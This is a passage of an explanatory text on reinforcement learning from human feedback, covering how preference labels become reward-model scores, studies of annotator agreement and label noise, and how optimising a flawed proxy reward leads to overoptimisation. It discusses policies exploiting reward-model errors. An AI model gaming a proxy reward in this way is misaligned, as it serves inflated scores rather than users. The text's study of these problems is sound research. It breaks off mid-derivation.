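# Gold reward and learned proxy reward: how annotation noise and training randomness make preference models imperfect

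## What the gold reward and the proxy reward are

Developers train chat assistants partly on comparisons between answers. People say which of two answers is better, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the network scores highly. This network is called a reward model, or preference model, and its score is the proxy reward. The gold reward is an idealised score that would reflect what users truly prefer. Nobody can observe it directly, so developers train the assistant on the proxy instead, even where the two disagree.

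In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example of a prompt for which no answer key could exist. A user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One possible answer bluntly tells them to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another opens with sympathy, suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across, and then recommends rest. Neither contains a factual error. Which is better depends on what the user wanted, which they didn't say.

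### From one choice to a trained policy

Suppose a company shows the message and both answers to an annotator, who picks the warm one. The record of that choice, called a preference label, contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but usually not the annotator's reason.

The annotator is not the user who wrote the prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, that their labelers could only guess from a prompt's text what its writer had meant. OpenAI's announcement of the system, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), adds that the researchers who wrote the labelers' instructions and the customers who supplied prompts also influenced the labels. It concedes that the labels are not guaranteed to match the preferences of any broader group.

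Later systems follow InstructGPT's training procedure, with variations. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, though these are far from independent. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the comparisons, which covered about 33,000 prompts. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model with reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, without human labels. The policy (the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers) wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and the algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable.

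Reward models are used because human feedback is slow and expensive to collect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, where a learning system may need thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to watch. Annotators compared clips one or two seconds long, and a learned reward function supplied the rest of the feedback. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the same idea for text, with annotators choosing the best of four continuations.

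Other proxies are now used alongside trained reward models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists rules that check an answer's format or correctness, and language models that act as judges. A rule can mark arithmetic but not a reply to a nervous speaker. According to Lambert, a strong language model now does the annotator's job of comparing responses in most of the popular preference datasets for direct training methods.

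### How choices become scores

A reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model. Engineers remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and attach a small one that outputs a single number. A choice between two answers then has to count as evidence about two such numbers, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It makes the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given prompt $x$, a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

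$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the warm answer scores 1 point more than the blunt one, the formula predicts that annotators will prefer it 73% of the time. With no gap the prediction is 50%, and with a 3-point gap it is 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

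Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the warm answer is the chosen one, a model that scores it 1 point above the rejected answer has a loss of 0.31, and a model that scores it 1 point below has a loss of 1.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

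Under this loss, a mistaken label can influence training much more than a correct one. The gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude $1 - \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, which is small when the model already agrees with the label and close to 1 when it strongly disagrees. If the model scores the better response 3 points above the worse one, a correct label gives a magnitude of about 0.05, while a mistaken label gives about 0.95, roughly twenty times as much.

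The formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons can determine only those differences. Adding 100 to every score, for example, leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. Because annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, the arbitrary constant can also differ between prompts, so an answer that scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another.

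*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry training captures only the relative order of answers, so nothing guarantees that the proxy is numerically close to the gold reward. For example, if annotators mostly compared blunt answers with other blunt answers and warm ones with other warm ones, the model could rank answers well within each group but estimate the difference in reward between the groups poorly.

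If labels followed the Bradley-Terry model and enough people judged each pair, the proportions of their choices would reveal the difference in reward between any two answers in a connected set of comparisons. In practice, hardly any pair is judged by that many people. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with public chatbot leaderboards, where 130 models were compared 1.7 million times. A typical preference dataset compares each answer only once, so it has half as many comparisons as answers. The reward model has to make up for the missing comparisons by treating similar texts alike, and it may be wrong about which texts are similar.

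### Ordinary randomness and mistakes

Under the Bradley-Terry model, with a gap of 1, about 27 annotators in 100 choose the blunt answer. Their labels contradict the ordering of the scores but aren't errors. The split shows how large the gap is, since 51 to 49 would mean that the answers are nearly equal and 95 to 5 that one is clearly better. If every annotator always picked the answer with the higher gold reward, a pair's labels would show only which answer scored higher, not by how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats both cases by dividing the gap by a noise scale. For a gap of 1, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring answer is 73% at a scale of 1 and 62% at a scale of 2. As the scale shrinks towards zero, the labels become deterministic.

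The randomness could come from differences between annotators. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that produces the formula this way. Every answer has a fixed true utility, and each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer and always picks the one with the higher total. Across annotators, the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. (A normal distribution would give Thurstone's 1927 model instead.) Under these assumptions, the 27% are people with different tastes. But the formula also follows if each person's choices are random, so that one person would pick the blunt answer 27 times out of 100. A dataset with one label per pair can't distinguish these two cases. The difference matters for how an assistant should behave, because in the first case about a quarter of users are better served by the blunt answer. Both explanations also assume that annotators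 have a stable preference to report, which some behavioural economists deny.

Mistakes such as misreading the prompt or clicking the wrong button, by contrast, are about as common on easy pairs as on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues modeled this by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because human error does not fall to zero however large the gap becomes. The preference probability is then $0.9\,\sigma(\text{gap}) + 0.05$, which never exceeds 95%.

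The correction matters much more for lopsided pairs than for close ones. If a tenth of the labels are random and the modeller ignores this, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.89, while a true gap of 5 is estimated as 2.8. The reward model therefore learns too small a gap between excellent and terrible answers. A single label favouring the blunt answer doesn't show whether the annotator preferred it or made a mistake; distinguishing the two requires the pattern over many labels.

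### Optimising the proxy

Reinforcement learning against a reward model nearly always comes with a restraint. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_0$ the model it started as. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_0$. It is the average, over answers written by the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under $\pi$ and under $\pi_0$. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes movement. Aouad and colleagues use a variant that maximizes the proxy reward while keeping the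 KL divergence below a fixed limit.

The penalised problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model is equally likely to write the blunt and the warm answer, and the proxy scores the warm one 1 point higher, the optimal policy favours the warm answer by 2.7 to 1 with $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 to 1 with $\beta = 0.1$. Errors in the proxy are also exponentiated, so overrating an answer by 0.2 multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.2 with $\beta = 1$ and by 7.4 with $\beta = 0.1$.

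Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone. The system draws n answers, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, a procedure that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes as a mildly optimised policy that needs no training. The output still follows a new distribution, and that distribution has a KL divergence from the old one:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

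The formula can be derived from the answers' ranks alone. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. Then $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a single random draw and has density $n u^{n-1}$ for the best of n draws. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives the expression above. For n = 16, the result is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. Raising n to 1,000 takes over sixty times as many answers but increases the result only to 5.9.

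The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. If a model always writes the same reply, choosing from sixteen draws changes nothing, so the true KL divergence is zero. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) therefore gives the formula as a bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) develops estimates that depend on the selected answer's original probability.

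Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, because any increasing transformation of the gold reward picks out the same best answer. This is true for best-of-n but not for the penalised objective, where the size of the gap between rewards appears in an exponential. For that objective, the concern in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* about unmeasured magnitudes is therefore a serious one.

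Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution to express the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$, plus a term that cancels when two answers share a prompt, and fits the policy directly to the preference labels with the same logistic loss. The proxy reward is implicit in the policy's probabilities, and a wrong label distorts it just as it would a separate reward model.

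### Three things that people call "gold"

The word "gold" comes from "gold standard", and researchers use it for three different things. One is the ideal preference. Aouad and colleagues use the term in this sense, defining the gold reward as a function that encodes human preferences and that nobody ever observes.

"Gold" can also refer to an expert's answer or a consensus label. *Make The Most of Prior Data* (2022), on text summarisation, calls the human-written reference a gold summary and assumes that it beats any machine-written candidate. Anyone can inspect such a reference, but it may be wrong, because an expert can write a poor summary and a majority of annotators can share a bias.

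A gold reward model is a large reward model that stands in for the human in an experiment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because human labels cost too much. The experimenter can query it without limit, and so knows the "true" score of every answer. Aouad and colleagues use a reward model with 70 billion parameters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a ready-made reward model with 8 billion parameters for its smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano, a general-purpose OpenAI model, for its larger ones.

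A gold reward model is itself a proxy for human judgment. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the gold evaluator was trained on human-written stories and preferences inferred from Reddit votes, and the paper calls it a learned anchor rather than an independent measure of writing quality. An experiment of this kind can measure exactly how far a small model's judgments differ from a large one's, but not how far the large model's judgments differ from readers'.

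### Where the proxy and the gold reward part

A reward model can miss the gold reward for several reasons, and most real ones probably suffer from all of them at once:

- Random label noise: annotators misread, tire or click the wrong button, in no particular pattern.
- Systematic label noise: annotators favour some feature, such as length or a confident tone, beyond what users want.
- Too little data: the comparisons leave many different scoring rules equally plausible.
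- A model that cannot express the gold reward: no setting of the network's weights would reproduce it, even with perfect labels.
- Training stochasticity: chance elements such as starting weights and data order, which a random seed fixes, lead to different scores from the same labels.
- Answers unlike the training data: the policy writes things that no annotator has compared, and the reward model extrapolates.

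More labels average out random noise and narrow the range of plausible rules, but they don't correct a bias that every new annotator shares. The usual training method also introduces randomness. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, for example, the scoring layer starts out as a random linear function. Extrapolation is hard to avoid too, because optimisation changes what the policy writes. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT came from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The reward model then had to score outputs from policies that had.

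Optimisation also exploits any errors in the reward model. Gao and colleagues state Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose sixteen answers to the nervous speaker all have the same gold reward, but the reward model's score for each is off by a different amount. Best-of-16 then returns the answer with the most inflated score, so the proxy reward rises but the user is no better off. If the feature that inflates the score also makes answers worse, as padding them with reassurance might, harder selection raises the proxy reward while lowering the gold reward, which is called overoptimisation.

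## Studies of annotators: how far labels stray from stable preferences

Researchers can measure how often two people shown the same pair of answers choose the same one, and how often one person makes the same choice when shown a pair again. These rates give only indirect evidence of how many preference labels contradict the gold reward, because the gold reward can't be observed.

### How often annotators agree

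Ouyang and colleagues report that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A separate group, who had not taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI paper, reports 72% agreement, compared with the 50% expected if two people guessed.

Agreement on other datasets mostly falls between 60% and 80%. Anthropic's 2022 paper on its helpful and harmless data reports about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. On MT-Bench (2023), a set of two-turn questions for comparing chatbots, human judges agreed 81% of the time, excluding ties. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which compares openly available chat models, reports 72% agreement on 119 pairs, counting half a point whenever one of the two annotators chose a tie. *HREF* (2024), a test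 of how well models follow instructions, collected four labels for each of 1,752 items and found 67% agreement on average, ranging from 60% to 74% across 11 kinds of task. Agreement also depends on the question annotators are asked. Annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed 70% of the time about helpfulness and 86% about harmlessness.

Annotators agree less often when the answers are similar. In the summarisation project, OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same trained policy, and about 80% of the easiest, which were between a human-written summary and one from a simpler model. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95%. Some of the original disagreement probably came from oversights that a colleague could point out, but some researchers may simply have given way.

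### What 73% agreement implies

Suppose that one answer in each pair has the higher gold reward, that every annotator picks it with the same probability $a$, and that annotators err independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $A$ is

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If annotators agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time. A reward model that ranked every pair correctly would match only 84% of single labels, because the other 16% are wrong. A model that scores 75% against such labels is therefore closer to perfect than it looks. For the harmlessness labels in *RMB*, with 86% agreement, the same calculation gives a maximum of 92%.

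The summarisation data allow a rough test of the independence assumption. When OpenAI took the majority of three labels instead of a single one, agreement with its researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have risen to 78% if the labelers had erred independently at a constant rate, and would have stayed at 72% if they had all made the same mistakes. The result therefore fits independent errors well, although this comparison can't detect mistakes that labelers and researchers shared.

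The assumption fails when some pairs are much harder than others. Suppose everyone judges the easy pairs correctly and guesses on the rest. If 54% of the pairs are guesses, annotators agree 73% of the time, but each is right only 73% of the time. When errors on each pair are independent, 73% agreement allows an accuracy of at most 84%, and accuracy is lower if difficulty is uneven. A shared bias is worse. If every annotator favours the longer answer, they agree perfectly even when that answer is worse, so high agreement doesn't guarantee good labels.

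Nor does a low rate prove that labels are bad. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of about 1.65 makes people split 84 to 16, which produces 73% agreement without anyone making a mistake. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, combine such close calls with carelessness. In their model, an annotator attends to a pair with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. If $p$ is the chance that an attentive annotator prefers the first answer, and $p_e$ the chance that an expert checker does, the two agree with probability

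$$\tfrac12 + 2\eta\,(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$$

If an annotator and an expert share the same tastes, an always attentive annotator agrees with the expert on about 90% of pairs that split people 95 to 5, but on only 52% of pairs that split them 60 to 40. An annotator who flips a coin half the time still reaches 70% agreement on the 95-to-5 pairs. A careless annotator with easy pairs can therefore look better than a careful one with hard pairs. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three public datasets, where most pairs are close calls, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator to tell careful work from careless, even under optimistic assumptions.

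### Asking the same person twice

Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice. Each annotator is then compared only with themselves, so differences in taste between people don't interfere. An annotator repeats their first choice with probability $\tfrac12 + \eta(1-\delta)/2$, where $\delta$ measures how often even an attentive annotator in effect guesses.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether annotators repeat their judgments. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Agreement was 74% where they had first called an answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

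The participants agreed with themselves no more often than InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. With 75 judgments, the margin of error is about 11 points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" on their return, which counted as a failure to repeat. If we take the 68% at face value, the formula of Liu and colleagues gives $\eta(1-\delta) = 0.36$. Frequent changes in preference alone could produce that value, and so could frequent inattention.

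Annotators can also disagree with each other while staying consistent with themselves. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Their agreement was weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. But when the same person rated a pair again, after a long delay and with the answers in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. This is limited evidence about preferences, because the annotators rated similarity and one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale. Still, they differed from each other far more than from themselves, so it would have been a mistake to treat their disagreement as random error.

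### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no preference to report. They start from survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question months apart were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered because somebody asked. Ghafouri and colleagues call such a response a non-attitude.

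A genuine preference should survive a delay and a change of wording. A constructed preference may not, because the person works it out on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. In a well-known experiment, people chose differently when a treatment was described as having a 90% survival rate than when it was described as having a 10% mortality rate, though the two descriptions are equivalent. A measurement artefact comes from the procedure, as when an annotator misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer. Even stable answers can mislead if one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking twice can't expose this problem, because each annotator will repeat their own judgments.

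Ghafouri and colleagues looked for evidence in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored responses to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these (20%), the scores differed by 15 points or more, which they counted as inconsistent. Of the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were all the same, they classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

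The 20% figure overstates the problem because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different texts, as they should if one text is better. We can't estimate the true rate from the 44 strict cases either, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. A larger robustness check finds inconsistency in about 55% of pairs, but this rate is nearly the same for loosely similar prompts and identical ones, as one would expect if differences between the answers, rather than unstable tastes, caused most of the variation.

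The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which subjects people could have preferences about. They labelled all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. The link between small talk and non-attitudes comes largely from this coding rule.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. It has no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs of similar prompts, three of which they judged equivalent in meaning. On those three pairs, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls "to rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's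 power output while suppressing automatic shutdown.

Those two requests may not be equivalent. Annotators rated the first request 15 points more harmful on average, and they may have seen a real difference between causing a surge and seeking more power. A pair about reverse-engineering an app is better evidence. The two versions had almost the same average rating, 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. Here too, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

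### The 18.6% result and the random-utility reply

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. This analysis used a different measure of inconsistency: the variance of a person's ratings across prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance expected in random groups of that person's ratings. Annotators in the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

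Prompts on a single theme can differ greatly in harm. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about preventing self-injury and 95 to a request for methods will seem less consistent than one who gives both 90, but may be reading more carefully. The consistency measure could therefore be selecting strict annotators instead of reliable ones, which would also explain why the "consistent" half gives higher harm ratings.

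The details of the filtering are also unclear. In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. They don't show how 18.6% follows from these counts. In their summary, they also describe the 13-point difference between the two halves as a shift caused by filtering, but dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. They leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

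Defenders of standard reward modelling can reply that it does not require perfectly stable answers, because a random-utility model such as Bradley-Terry treats inconsistent choices as a sign of a weak preference. Even non-attitudes may be harmless in comparisons. If nobody cares which of two greetings a chatbot uses, the labels split evenly and the fitted scores are correctly equal. Moreover, PRISM and PluriHarms record scores for single items, and a person whose scores drift could still rank two answers the same way each time.

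Pooled judgments can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human comparisons into random halves and estimated preferences from each half separately. The split-half reliability was 0.97, where 1 means that the halves match perfectly.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept the random-utility reading for many constructed preferences, but object that it treats all variation alike, including variation caused by wording or answer order, which can shift many people's answers in the same direction. Splitting a dataset in half can't detect such a shift, since it appears in both halves. The objection is sound in principle, but their data provide little evidence of how large the shift is. The 13-point difference is their main evidence that inconsistency has a direction, and differences in strictness could explain it.

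### An audit of Anthropic's data

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked for bad labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, a dataset that many researchers train on. They scored every pair with eight highly ranked reward models. All eight models agreed with the human label on 37% of the pairs, only one to three agreed on 19%, and none agreed on 7%. On more than a quarter of the pairs, then, at least five of the eight models disagreed with the human label.

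Like other "gold" reward models, these make errors, so three people re-labelled 160 pairs to check whether the models or the original labels were right. They labelled 40 pairs for each number of models that agreed with the original label. They explained every choice and could call both answers good or both bad. They agreed with an original label more often when more models had agreed with it, so the models' votes carry information about label quality.

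The explanations pointed to six causes of unreliable labels:

- The original annotator plainly chose the worse answer.
- The question was a matter of taste, such as where to travel.
- Annotators applied different criteria, for example preferring a direct answer or a follow-up question.
- Annotators saw the same flaw but disagreed about how serious it was.
- Both answers gave harmful advice.
- Both answers were wrong or irrelevant.

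Where all eight models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label, 64% of the cases were plain mistakes. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original annotator preferred an answer that suggested board games again to one that proposed dancing, hiking and cooking together. But all eight models disagreed with the original label on only 7% of the dataset, so plain mistakes in that group make up at most about 4.6% of all labels.

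Where the three new annotators disagreed, mistakes explained just 2% of cases, while 37% came from different views of how serious a flaw was, 29% from different criteria and 28% from matters of taste. In three-quarters of the cases where the majority called both answers bad, the reason was that the answers were harmful, wrong or irrelevant. The original annotators could not reject both answers, so the form produced arbitrary labels in those cases by making them pick a winner.

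Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the dataset by reversing the labels that all eight models opposed and removing the harmlessness pairs whose labels only one to three models supported. They kept most disputes over taste and criteria. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimisation on the original data and on the cleaned data. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts and judged the answers from the model trained on cleaned data better or equal in 77% of cases. Accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%.

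Each model was tested on its own version of the test set, however, and the cleaning had made the labels in the second version easier to predict. The 11-point rise therefore reflects both better learning and an easier test. GPT-4o may also share preferences with the eight reward models, in which case cleaning would have moved the data towards the preferences of AI judges. People would have to judge the final answers to rule that out.

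Another study supports the view that annotators make fairly few obvious mistakes on clear pairs. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) selected the 10% of pairs in each of six datasets about which a reward model was most certain. In most of the datasets, the model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90% of these pairs. They suggest using such pairs as hidden checks on annotators. In an experiment with 90 people, failing these checks predicted poor work on other pairs better than failing to follow an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option."

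### Noise rates estimated by a model

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists much higher estimated noise rates of 39% for Anthropic's dataset, also called HH-RLHF, and 48% for SHP, a collection based on Reddit votes. For three other datasets, it lists rates between 1.4% and 6.1%.

Cleanlab, a program for finding mislabelled data, flagged 125,334 of the 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF as suspicious, but no one confirmed that these labels were wrong. Such programs flag labels that conflict with a model's prediction. A conflict may mean that the annotator was wrong, that the model was wrong, or that the pair was a close call.

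The format of the data could add many false alarms. The method of Pan and colleagues treats each answer as having its own score, whereas the labels in HH-RLHF and SHP compare two answers. A good answer can therefore be labeled rejected, and a poor one chosen, depending on the answer it was compared with. If the program processed answers one at a time, it would flag many correct labels as suspect.

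The audit by Yeh and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that 39% of Anthropic's labels are random errors. If they were, even a perfect model could match only 61% of held-out labels. The model that Yeh and colleagues trained on the uncleaned data matched 72%, so at most about 28% of the labels can be random errors. Systematic errors could be more common than that, because a model can learn to predict them.

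### Shifts that annotators share

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe one way errors could become systematic. They suggest that sustained stress, for instance from reading about abuse and self-harm, may lead annotators to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from annotators under such stress, and the stress raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$, the share of labels favouring that answer rises by $f\delta$.

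In their example, 20% of labels come from affected annotators and the shift is 15 percentage points, so a pair that would have split 50 to 50 splits 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions only measures the 53% more precisely. The fitted reward gap is only 0.12, but with a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1, it increases the optimal policy's odds of giving the comforting answer by a factor of 3.3.

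Shared working conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it seems. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. These annotators' labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people.

All these numbers are illustrative. Studies and press reports document psychological strain among content moderators, but nobody has shown that this strain changes preference labels. The hypothesis predicts that an annotator's preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing material. Only companies with records of individual annotators can check this. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions.

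### Disagreement without error

Labels can mislead a reward model even when every annotator is attentive, consistent and sincere. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that influences people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is.

A hypothetical version of the nervous speaker example has three possible answers: blunt advice (A), a mixture of advice and sympathy (B), and pure sympathy (C). In it, 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the results are as follows.

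| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B (mixed) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C (sympathy) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to either rival, but the fitted reward ranks B first. Bradley-Terry training chooses scores that reproduce each answer's average win rate, and B's average is higher than A's because everyone prefers B to C. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that reward learning with hidden context follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by their average win rate against all the others.

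The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer collects. Without any comparisons between B and C, labels from the same people with the same tastes would put A first, 0.41 points above both. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that a wide spread can show that people disagree.

Whether B is the wrong winner depends on what the gold reward should represent. Nobody ranks B last, and B would satisfy people more on average if the 40% strongly dislike blunt advice while the others barely mind the mixture. We can't tell from the labels whether this is the case, because they don't record how strongly anyone feels.

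Two random annotators in this example agree on 68% of comparisons. Under the formula for independent errors, that would mean each is right 80% of the time, but nobody has made a mistake, and everyone would repeat every choice if asked again. Filtering out the minority's labels as noise would raise agreement to 100% and put A first, even though 40% of the annotators like A least.

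## Mathematical results: what optimisation does to a reward with errors

Optimisation selects answers using the reward model's scores, which include its errors, whatever their cause. The simplest way to work out the consequences is to treat each proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error independent of it.

### Independent errors

Call an answer's gold reward $V$, the error $X$ and the proxy reward $U = V + X$. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with mean zero across the starting model's answers to a prompt. An answer with a high proxy reward is then probably better than average, but it has probably also had a lucky error. For normal variables, the best prediction of $V$ from $U$ is a straight line with slope $\mathrm{Cov}(U,V)/\mathrm{Var}(U)$. Independence makes the covariance equal to $\mathrm{Var}(V)$, so

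$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\;u$$

This shrinkage is called regressional Goodhart. If the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope is 1/1.25, or 0.8, and the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 1.118. The highest of sixteen draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so best-of-16 raises the proxy reward by about 1.97 and the gold reward by about 1.58. A developer who trusted the proxy would overestimate the gain by 0.39, but users would still get 89% of the 1.77 gain that a perfect reward model would give.

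Larger errors widen the gap between the proxy and gold rewards, but selection still raises the gold reward. With an error standard deviation of 2, best-of-16 raises the proxy reward by 3.95 and the gold reward by only 0.79. In this model, a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward, so more selection always helps and overoptimisation can't occur. With the original error standard deviation of 0.5, best-of-1,000 reaches a gold reward of 2.90.

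For a policy trained with a KL penalty, there is an exact condition for when gold reward starts to fall. The optimal policy $\pi_\lambda$ multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\lambda U}$, where $\lambda = 1/\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. Differentiating the average gold reward under that policy gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[V] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(U,V)$$

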